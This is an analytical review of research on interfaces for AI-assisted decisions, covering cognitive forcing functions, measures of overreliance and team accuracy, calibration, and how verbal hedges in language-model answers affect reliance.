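# Interface designs that strengthen user judgment rather than replace it

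## What it means to strengthen judgment

Many people now make decisions with the help of an AI system's suggestions, such as doctors diagnosing patients and lenders reviewing applications. How much the suggestions help depends partly on the underlying AI model and partly on the interface, the screens and steps through which people receive them. Much of the research on interfaces responds to a disappointing result. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) noted that in most experiments, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Designers had expected the pair to outperform both. People often followed wrong suggestions, and adding explanations did little to help.

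One approach is to build interfaces that make people think before accepting a model's suggestion, to strengthen their judgment rather than replace it. A related business claim is that such a product keeps its advantage even when competitors use the same model or a better one. Neither the aim nor the claim can be tested until "strengthening judgment" is clearly defined, and the phrase has several meanings.

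### One model, two interfaces

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Every physician used the same AI, a version of GPT-4 customised with a system prompt (instructions given to the model before the user's first message). The two groups differed mostly in the order of events. In the AI-first group, the doctor pasted in the case at the start and could read the AI's ranked diagnoses before writing anything. In the answer-first group, the doctor worked the case alone with ordinary references such as PubMed and wrote down an answer. The AI's analysis appeared only after that, with a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, and the doctor kept or revised the original answer.

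Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source. AI-first doctors averaged 85% and answer-first doctors 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both averages were higher than the 75% that the answer-first doctors had scored before they saw the AI. The AI-first group did better by 8.9% on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test closest to patient care, and that difference was significant. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), numerically higher than both groups.

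So asking for the doctor's own answer first did not improve immediate accuracy and may have reduced it. It did make the doctor reason through each case, and it left a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's analysis. Transcripts also suggested that the doctor's answer had influenced that analysis, even though the system prompt told the model to produce it independently. Whether the answer-first interface strengthened judgment depends on which of these effects one counts.

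### Reliance and accuracy

Overreliance is accepting an AI suggestion that is wrong, and experimenters usually measure it as the share of wrong suggestions the person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting a suggestion that is right, measured as the share of right suggestions the person rejects. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of AI-assisted predictions about income and reoffending, uses both measures and considers reliance more appropriate when they are lower.

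Researchers do not fully agree on how to count overreliance. Suppose a doctor and an AI separately reach the same wrong diagnosis. Ten of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) follow a traditional view that counts this as overreliance. Another ten follow a newer view that scores only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The reason for the newer view, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), is that when the two already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same. The traditional figure therefore includes some errors that people would have made anyway.

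The newer method also has a limitation, because experimenters have to ask participants for their first answer. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants decided before seeing the AI's advice, which is the same step the answer-first interface added for Everett's doctors. Reliance figures from such studies probably describe people who have already been prompted to think, and many everyday products don't give that prompt.

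Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with AI advice. Unassisted performance is how well a person does once the AI is taken away. Everett's 75% comes from before the doctors saw the AI, and none of the trial's listed outcomes tests them again without it, so the figure is not quite a measure of unassisted performance.

A design can easily improve one of these measures while worsening another. If a product put a prominent warning on every suggestion, people would probably accept fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, so overreliance would fall and underreliance would rise. Team accuracy could rise or fall.

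### The accuracy condition

Suppose an AI offers a suggestion in every case and is right in a share *a* of them. A person reviews each one. Of the right suggestions, the person spoils a share *s* by putting a wrong answer in place of a right one, which leaves *a*(1 − *s*) of all cases right. Of the wrong suggestions, which make up 1 − *a* of the cases, the person corrects a share *c*, and this adds (1 − *a*)*c*. Together:

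team accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The AI alone would score *a*. Subtracting that leaves the person's own contribution, (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*, or corrections minus damage. It is positive only if

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

To improve on the accuracy of an AI that is right 80% of the time, a person must correct its wrong suggestions at more than four times the rate at which they overturn its right ones, because there are four times as many right ones. The required ratio rises as models become more accurate. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023), Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues use the same accounting for yes-or-no decisions, and call it complementarity when the person's involvement raises accuracy above what the AI would reach alone.

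Suppose an AI's suggestions are right in 80 of 100 cases. One person accepts every suggestion. Another uses a new design that prompts more checking, and overrules 8 of the 20 wrong suggestions and 10 of the 80 right ones.

| | Accepts everything | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong suggestions overruled, answer now right | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong suggestions overruled, answer still wrong | 0 | 3 |
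| Right suggestions accepted | 80 | 70 |
| Right suggestions overruled, answer still right | 0 | 5 |
| Right suggestions overruled, answer now wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Overreliance | 100% | 60% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 12.5% |
| Team accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Overreliance drops by 40 percentage points, but the person makes no more correct decisions than before. Here *c* is 5/20, or 25%, and *s* is 5/80, or 6.25%, so the ratio is exactly 4 and the person breaks even. Buçinca and her colleagues found a similar pattern with real people when they tested designs that demand more thought. On one measure, participants accepted 48% of wrong suggestions, down from 64%, but performance over all the cases did not differ significantly.

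In the rows where overruling changes nothing, a doctor can replace one mistaken diagnosis with another, or a good treatment with an equally good one. This can happen only when a task has several possible answers. In a yes-or-no task, every overruling flips the outcome, so the same 18 overrulings would give 70 + 8 = 78 right decisions, fewer than the AI would get right alone.

The number of suggestions a person accepts is, by itself, a poor measure of their judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person who accepts 7 of its suggestions. Final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 the person accepts. If the person cannot tell good suggestions from bad, expected accuracy is 58%, compared with 70% for accepting everything. Such a person overrules right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, so *c*/*s* is 1,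 which is too low to improve on any AI that is right more than half the time. An interface that makes people more suspicious without helping them identify the wrong suggestions will lower accuracy in that setting.

### Three aims in one phrase

Strengthening judgment may mean helping people make better decisions now. The accuracy of the person and the AI working together measures this, but the baseline needs to be stated. In Everett's study, doctors did clearly better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone.

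They may instead want more skill later, meaning better unassisted performance. Skill can change independently of team accuracy, because the effort that builds a skill is often the effort that a good assistant saves. How helpful something feels is a poor guide to how much skill it builds. Buçinca and her colleagues cite education research in which students preferred easy, passive teaching and believed they learned more from it, while tests showed that they learned more from demanding, active teaching. An answer-first interface might leave today's accuracy unchanged and still improve unassisted performance after a year of practice, or it might not, and a single session cannot show which.

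Another goal is that decisions remain the person's own, which is harder to define. A clerk who signs whatever the screen proposes has formal authority over every decision but makes none of them in any sense that matters. The nearest existing measure is probably what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, which two of their 22 studies use. It tracks how far the AI's advice changes a person's decision and classifies the change as beneficial or detrimental. Because that classification depends on whether the final answer was right, it still measures accuracy more than ownership. Ownership would depend more on whether the person had reasons, could give them, and would have decided differently had the reasons been different.

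The three aims of good decisions, skill and control over one's choices conflict in ordinary cases. Someone who refuses all AI advice makes every decision themselves and gets constant practice, but may decide worse than they would have with the advice. A product that is excellent for today's decisions may do nothing for the user's skill. When a company advertises that its product strengthens judgment, readers can ask which of the three aims its evidence concerns.

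### The person who learns to defer

Suppose someone who is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases uses an AI that is right in 95, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with the AI in about 32 cases, and the AI will be right in 28 or 29 of those. If they always went with their own answer, they would correct 70% of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.7) but overturn 30% of its right answers (*s* = 0.3). The ratio of *c* to *s* would be about 2.3, and it would have to exceed 19 for overriding the AI to improve accuracy. Unless they have some further clue about when the AI fails, their best policy is to accept all its answers, and after some months they work this out and do so.

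Someone who accepts every recommendation from an AI more accurate than they are makes the best decisions available to them, yet scores 100% overreliance on the standard measure, the worst possible result. Researchers disagree about whether this person is exercising stronger judgment or giving it up. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines overreliance by comparing performance. A user over-relies by trusting an AI that does worse than they would, and under-relies by failing to use one that does better, like a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. By that standard, this person relies on the AI exactly as they should. Raees and Papangelis argue that someone who follows a highly accurate system on everything may perform well but is merely complying, which they do not consider appropriate reliance.

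Both positions are defensible because they serve different aims. If the aim is better decisions now, the person who defers has done well, and a design that discouraged this would do harm. Deferring looks worse for later skill, since the person gets little practice on the task and would be back at 70, or lower, without the AI.

When people defer to an AI, whether the decisions are still their own depends on how they came to defer. A patient who chooses a surgeon after looking into her record has exercised judgment about the surgeon, though not about the incision. This kind of knowledge also has practical value, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work in which people who understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses did better as a team with it, though the AI itself was no more accurate. Someone who accepts everything out of habit lacks this knowledge, but as long as the AI stays equally good,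 their record will be identical to that of someone who defers because they know its strengths.

When an AI gets worse or the cases change, a person who defers to it because of its track record will notice the decline and start to overrule it, provided they can see how decisions turn out, while a person who accepts its answers out of habit will keep accepting them. *Reliance Drills* sketches an experiment that could tell these two people apart, in which the tester artificially changes whether the AI or the human is better. Such a test would be a better measure of a person's judgment than an overreliance figure from a single session, and it suggests that good design should sometimes teach people when to defer.

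### Four kinds of design

Designers have mostly tried four ways to get people to think with an AI rather than merely accept its output. A cognitive forcing function makes the person think at the moment of decision, before accepting advice, for example by having them write down their own answer first or wait for the AI's suggestion to appear. An uncertainty display uses numbers, words or highlighting to show how likely the AI's output is to be wrong, so that people doubt the cases that deserve it. Interfaces that show reasoning give the person something to check, either an explanation of the suggestion or a full or summarized reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its answer. In an answer-withholding mode, the AI holds back or delays a solution it could give, usually to build the user's later skill. The Socratic version guides the user with questions.

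## Cognitive forcing functions

Doctors used cognitive forcing functions before designers applied them to AI. A doctor who misses a diagnosis often knows enough to make it, but settles on an answer too soon or fits the evidence together badly. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes cognitive bias as an important source of diagnostic error that is difficult to understand and teach. Courses and simulations make clinicians aware of common traps, in the hope that they will remember them later. A cognitive forcing function instead intervenes while the doctor is making the decision. It may be a checklist, a diagnostic time-out in which the doctor pauses before committing to an answer, or a requirement to explicitly rule out one alternative. According to the studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite, these steps improve diagnostic accuracy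 more than the courses do.

The usual justification for cognitive forcing functions comes from dual-process theory. System 1 thinking is fast and automatic and relies on shortcuts. System 2 thinking is slow and deliberate, and people use it sparingly because it takes effort. Designers who attach an explanation to every AI suggestion assume that users will read each one with System 2 and spot the faulty ones. Buçinca and colleagues think users save effort by forming a general view of how good the AI is and using that to decide how much to follow it. They think the presence of an explanation can raise that view, whatever the explanation contains. Other researchers put more weight on the effort of checking, and expect people to check an explanation when that is easier than solving the problem themselves. If users' reliance on a general view of the AI is the problem, a better explanation won't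 help much until something interrupts that habit.

Much of an experienced doctor's skill is quick, System 1 pattern recognition, though, and most quick judgments are fine. Forcing functions interrupt good judgments as well as bad ones, which is one reason to expect them to cause some underreliance even as they prevent overreliance.

### Five forms

Researchers have tried at least five kinds of forcing function on people working with AI. Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three in the table below, and Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the other two on people reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing.

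| Form | What the person must do | How to get through it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Record an answer before seeing the AI's | Enter a careless guess |
| Wait | Sit through a delay before the suggestion appears | Look at something else |
| Ask for the advice | Click a button to see the suggestion | Click at once |
| Find the assumption | Say what the AI took for granted in a step of its plan | Pick any option on the list |
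| Say what would change | Name the plan's most critical step and say what would follow if it failed | Pick a step and write something vague |

The forms rest on different ideas about what goes wrong. Deciding first guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. One reason to let people ask for advice is that they may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. The two questions about a plan come from a framework by the psychologist Diane Halpern, who lists argument analysis and hypothesis testing among the skills that make up critical thinking. Finding an assumption exercises argument analysis, and saying what would change exercises hypothesis testing.

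The delay may not belong on this list. In Buçinca's version, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. The researchers expected people to form a guess while they waited and then use the explanation to check it, but nothing in the interface required a guess or indicated that the pause was for the user's benefit. Unlike a doctor in a diagnostic time-out, who knows what the time is for, someone watching a loading screen may turn to something else.

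Whether a delay forces thought therefore depends on what people do during it, which the experiment did not record. The experiment found no significant differences among the three forcing designs on any measure, but this is weak evidence that waiting works like the others, because 199 people spread over several conditions could easily have been too few to detect a moderate difference. It seems best to call a delay an opportunity to think. Requiring people to decide first better fits the name "forcing function" because they must at least record an answer, although they can do that carelessly too.

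### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues used decisions about food because ordinary people could make them. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten. They then chose a replacement, again from about ten, that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. Guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

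The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how often and in what way it failed. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. Each suggestion included estimates of how much the swap would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

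One design had no AI. Two others showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. The researchers grouped these two designs as simple explanations. The forcing group consisted of the 30-second wait, the button that revealed the suggestion on request, and a version in which people answered first and could then revise. Each person completed two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block and a practice question at the start of each. The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs that the paper does not report, which left 199 people.

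| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate source right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Carbohydrate source right, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong carbohydrate source accepted from the AI | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The second row shows the evidence for forcing. When the AI was wrong, people with simple explanations found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, and forcing raised this to 27%. On those questions, people did worse with any version of the AI than without it, when nearly half found the right ingredient. Forcing also lowered the share of people who took the AI's wrong ingredient, but when the researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement, the fall in overreliance (30% to 26%) was not significant.

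The gain disappears over all questions, and the team accuracy formula shows roughly why. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the 56% average for simple explanations implies that people were right in about 72% of the cases where the AI was right. For forcing, the same calculation gives about 67%. These figures are approximate because the published averages are adjusted estimates from a statistical model. They suggest that forcing raised the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected (*c*) from 8% to 27%, but also raised the share of right suggestions that they spoiled (*s*) from about 28% to 33%. The 19-point gain on a quarter of the questions adds nearly 5 points to overall accuracy, while the 5-point loss on the other three quarters removes nearly 4.

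The team's accuracy also stayed far below the AI's 75%. To beat the AI, people must correct its errors at more than three times the rate at which they spoil its correct answers (*c*/*s* > 3). This ratio was about 0.3 with simple explanations and about 0.8 with forcing. At a spoiling rate of 33%, people would have had to correct almost every AI error just to match its accuracy.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to overreliance. Overreliance explains why people added so little when the AI failed, but it cannot by itself put a team below its AI, because somebody who accepted every suggestion would have matched the AI's 75%. The shortfall came from people replacing correct suggestions with something worse, and none of the three designs did anything to stop that. Some people in the request condition may never have looked at the suggestion, and careless clicking, common in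 paid online studies, would also count as replacing a correct suggestion. More careful users might have done better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

### What users thought of it

*To Trust or to Think* found that people rated forcing designs slightly lower than simple explanations on two measures, but neither difference was significant. On a five-point scale, their wish to use the system often averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with simple explanations, and their trust in it averaged 3.72 and 3.91. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult, and they preferred either kind of help to having no AI. These averages are milder than the paper's abstract, which states that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The paper is often cited for the finding that users dislike what helps them.

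The evidence for a trade-off comes mostly from correlations. The more people liked or trusted a system, the worse they did on the questions where the AI was wrong, and people who found the task harder were better at catching the AI's mistakes about carbohydrates. Forcing functions could produce these patterns if they help by being demanding. The patterns may also reflect differences among users, since a trusting person will probably rate any AI highly and accept its errors, whatever the interface. The experiment supports the claim that liking a system is a poor sign of how well one uses it more firmly than the claim that users reject forcing functions.

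Ratings differed more among people who enjoy thinking. Need for cognition is a stable personality trait, the extent to which someone enjoys and seeks out mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split their participants at the median. They were checking for intervention-generated inequality, a term from public health for when a measure helps most people but helps the already advantaged more. The half with higher need for cognition did better at the task to begin with, getting both choices right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the other half.

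Whether forcing widened this gap depends on the outcome. When the AI was wrong, both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the carbohydrate source, from 8% to 29% for people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% for people low in it. The high group also got both choices right significantly more often with forcing, rising from 2% to 11%, while the low group's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. The paper concludes that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think. That is plausible, but a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other does not establish that the groups differ, and at these low rates a few answers could move the percentages noticeably.

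People high in need for cognition, whom forcing appeared to help most, also trusted the forcing designs less than the simple explanations (3.56 against 3.89) and were less keen to use them (3.44 against 3.75). People low in need for cognition rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that designers could impose stricter forcing on people who do not enjoy thinking, since those people need it more and seem not to mind it. The experiment did not test this suggestion, and people who did not mind mild forcing might well object to a stricter kind.

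### Questions about an AI's plan

Choosing an ingredient is a small decision with a right answer, but many people now use AI to produce longer work. For this work, AI tools often first show a plan listing the steps they will take. Users reviewing a plan have to judge whether the approach makes sense, not just accept or reject a suggestion. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on such plans with 214 online participants.

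Each participant reviewed AI-generated work for five writing tasks, including analyzing product reviews and tidying council minutes. For each task they received a plan and a full draft, both prepared in advance with GPT-4o so that everyone saw the same material. Three of the five plans contained a planted mistake (an incorrect step, a missing step, or several irrelevant steps) that carried through to the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, answered the forcing question, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted it as overreliance when a participant's feedback showed that they had accepted work with a planted mistake.

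One group had to choose a step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in it, either from multiple-choice options or in their own words. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed. In follow-up interviews with 12 other people, one participant was unsure how to begin checking a draft until the assumption question prompted them to return to a particular step. They then noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information missing from the source material.

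People who looked for assumptions had the lowest overreliance, significantly lower than people who considered what would change, who had the highest. Neither group differed significantly from the people who simply clicked to proceed, so the study provides stronger evidence for a difference between the two questions than for a benefit of asking either one. The assumption question did not increase the load people reported, and asking both questions was not significantly better than asking either alone.

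In the raw results, the assumption group was the most accurate, but a statistical model in the paper's appendix estimates that its odds of an accurate response were about 55% lower than the control group's, after adjusting for the task and for differences among participants. The model reverses the order of all four groups. It also shows people doing better on the flawed tasks, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. This reversal would occur if the model had coded accurate answers as inaccurate, in which case the assumption group did outperform the control group. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the finding deserves less weight than the abstract gives it.

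The result may also reflect the type of error tested. All the planted errors were planning errors, and asking what a plan assumes directs people to where such errors occur. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that asking what would change might be more useful later in programming or data analysis, when someone is checking edge cases.

The paper reports another mismatch between what people like and what works. Ratings of the two questions did not differ significantly, although the abstract says users found the what-would-change question more helpful, even though the assumption question worked better. People rated doing both as most helpful, but this had no clear advantage in their results. Of the 12 interviewees, who tried each question separately, six preferred the assumption question and four preferred the other. One said the what-would-change question "interrupted my thought process", which is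 roughly what a forcing function is meant to do.

### When forcing does not help

In another form of forcing, the AI shows only part of its working, so that the user has to complete the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested such partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations that reviews this literature, partial solutions reduced reliance on incorrect answers compared with no explanation, but by less than complete solutions did. Perhaps leaving out steps also removes chances to catch errors. The result at least suggests that extra effort helps only when users have something to apply it to.

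Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tried a similar idea with advice from a language model. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right about half the time. One group received ordinary advice. Another group received advice that left out the final answer. On the logic questions, it argued for an option without naming it, and on the jars, it stopped before the last step of the calculation, so people had to finish it themselves.

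Hiding the answer made people better at sticking to their own view when the advice was bad, but it also slowed them significantly and made them less willing to use good advice. The drop in willingness to use good advice was not significant on the logic questions, but it was on the jars, at least when the researchers counted any movement towards the AI's number as reliance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group with ordinary advice. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people may simply have decided the calculation was not worth doing.

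A fixed sentence reminding people to verify the information did best on the logic questions. It was the only intervention that significantly improved appropriate reliance, and it did so only on that task. A reminder is hardly a forcing function, since anyone can ignore it. It probably worked partly because every participant, including those given ordinary advice, had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Bo and colleagues required this because they reasoned that paid online workers who see a question and the AI's answer together have little reason to engage, which can inflate overreliance. The study therefore measured what each intervention added to one forcing function, and most added very little.

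Even then people used the advice poorly. On the logic questions they were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after the advice. They would have scored about 50% by accepting all of it, and 62% if they had always sided with whichever was right, their own answer or the AI's. In some cases people also gained more confidence after a wrong choice about whether to trust the AI than after a right one.

*AI Watchdog* reports a clearer failure. In a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The failure was greatest among people low in need for cognition, which fits the pattern Buçinca and colleagues thought they saw. In Everett's study, doctors who decided first also scored no higher than the AI-first group.

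None of these studies clearly shows that forcing makes overreliance worse. When forcing fails to help, it more often has no measurable effect or leads people to reject good and bad advice alike. The sessions were also short, at about 15 minutes in the meal experiment, ten in the study by Bo and colleagues, and an hour in Ghosh's. Researchers in these three studies did not bring people back later or measure how well they did afterwards without the AI, so the results cover decisions made that day but not effects on skill. Bo and colleagues worry that users would learn to ignore a fixed warning, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. People may well start answering a forcing question on autopilot too if they see it often enough.

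### Is interrupting people enough?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who has written about forcing functions on a statistics blog, finds results like these disappointing. If interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, the problem no longer seems hard. Worse, the results suggest that participants weren't deliberating in the first place, and that researchers investigating subtle misreadings of information were studying people who had barely read it. She expects the harder cases to be people who reason carefully but from mistaken beliefs, since stopping to think does little for them.

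She also offers two replies to her own doubt. An interruption may have a large effect compared with anything else a designer could try, which would suggest that the field has made only the easy gains so far. Its effect can also serve as a baseline that estimates how much attention alone contributes, so researchers can test whether a new explanation does anything beyond making people stop. In a comment under her post, one reader questions whether the remedy is as easy as it sounds, and recalls driving 45 minutes to work and realising on arrival that he had paid no attention to the drive.

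The meal experiment is a stronger reply because interrupting people was plainly not enough there. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people with simple explanations scored 41 points below people with no AI. Forcing recovered 19 of those points, but the other 22 remained after people had waited, clicked, or committed to an answer of their own. Some people presumably never thought about the question at all. Others may have thought about it and found the AI convincing, and Hullman is interested in this second group.

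Given her baseline, researchers should test an interface that pauses the user and then shows an elaborate explanation against one that only pauses the user. Few of the studies above do this. Bo and colleagues come close, since everyone in their experiment had to answer first. In that experiment, a one-sentence reminder helped more on the logic questions than a more elaborate display.

Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing thought only in the small share of cases where it is predicted to improve the decision. This would spare users most of the annoyance and leave most of the AI's correct suggestions alone. Their figures can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the benefit. If a product forced thought only when the AI was wrong and otherwise showed simple explanations, accuracy on the carbohydrate question would rise from 56% to about 61%. That is better than forcing everyone on every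 question, but still well short of the AI's 75%. It also assumes the product knows exactly when its AI is wrong, in which case it could simply withhold the suggestion. In practice, the product would have to estimate how likely each suggestion is to be wrong, and the forcing would be at best as well targeted as that estimate.

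## Uncertainty displays

A product can estimate how likely each suggestion is to be wrong and use that to decide when to make users think harder. Uncertainty displays instead show users the estimate and let them decide. They improve decisions only if the estimate is good, users read it correctly, and users who doubt a suggestion have a better alternative. Researchers have mostly studied the first two conditions, but several of their results depend on the third.

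### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and labels each answer with one of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |

At 60% this AI is perfectly calibrated, and at the two higher levels it is overconfident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each one by its share of the answers:

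ECE = (0.2 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.15) = 0.105

Systems produce many confidence values, so researchers group them into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so the same value can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture.

An AI that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. The 70% figure would help someone decide whether to use the AI at all, but it wouldn't help them tell which 30 of 100 answers to doubt. This AI lacks discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Perfect discrimination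 scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5, as does the AI that always gives 70%.

An AI can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, as it would be if it gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Users who took these numbers at face value would accept every answer, unless they noticed the pattern and used it to reject the wrong ones.

A person can improve on an AI's answers when its stated confidence discriminates between answers that are more and less likely to be right. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence, and a person is also right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The person scores 70 out of 100 whether they follow the AI or ignore it. A second AI is equally accurate and well calibrated, but states 90% confidence on half its answers and 50% on the other half. The person can accept the 50 confident answers, of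 which 45 are right, and use their own judgment on the rest, getting 35 right, for a total of 80.

That gain depends on the person still getting 70% right on the questions where the AI gets only 50% right. If the person finds those questions just as hard as the AI does, they get 25 of the 50 right, and the total is back to 70.

### A percentage

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts from 1994 US census records, such as age, occupation and marital status. Each participant practised on 20 cases with feedback and then judged 40 more. They recorded their own prediction first, then saw information about the AI and chose between its answer and theirs. Some participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as how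 many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

The researchers checked that the model was well calibrated, and they drew the cases evenly from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%. This sample had more difficult cases than usual, so the AI was right 75% of the time, compared with 84% on an ordinary sample. People working alone were right 65% of the time.

Without confidence scores, participants switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether the model was sure or not. With scores, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%. The scores therefore made trust vary with the AI's reliability, as the researchers had hoped, but they didn't make the final decisions more accurate. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so the extra trust changed few answers. When it was unsure, participants were no more accurate than the AI, so relying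 on themselves didn't help.

Zhang and her colleagues also tried giving some participants an advantage by telling them that the AI had not seen the person's marital status, the most informative fact. This made no clear difference, but withholding the fact had only lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 83%, so the participants' extra knowledge could help very little. With nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Since everyone had to decide first, the experiment measured the effect of adding a confidence score to a forcing function.

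A display can also raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgment. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone were right 51% of the time. Information about the AI made people accept more of its suggestions, right and wrong alike, and this raised their accuracy because the AI was so much more accurate than they were.

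The same reasoning may explain an awkward finding that *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites from earlier work, in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. If users are too reluctant to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, exaggerated confidence helps by making them follow it more often. It would also make them more likely to accept its mistakes, and users who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to ignore the confidence numbers from then on.

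### Hedges in words

Most people who use a chatbot never see a confidence percentage, so they judge how reliable an answer is from the way it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well they do this. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers from three language models with the models' ordinary explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

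The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers' estimates did so only a little better than guessing, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. So very little of the models' useful information about which answers to doubt reached readers.

In a second experiment, 179 other people read answers from models told to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident when the models sounded surer, as they should be. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at spotting wrong answers. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are now several generations old, but the effect of length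 probably comes more from readers than from models.

To estimate what accurate hedging would achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation from existing data, and no reader used a system that hedged accurately throughout.

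Better estimates still did not produce better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and these were no more accurate in the matched subset. People chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time. The AI's overall accuracy was around 50%, so people did tend to reject its answers on questions where it was less accurate. But most of them did not know the subjects, so they had no better answer to give.

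The wording of a hedge strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports these rates for different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

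The percentages all appear to be multiples of four, which would fit about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be a difference of four people. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. People almost never relied on answers phrased with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", so a model that uses the phrase for answers that are usually right will cause a lot of underreliance.

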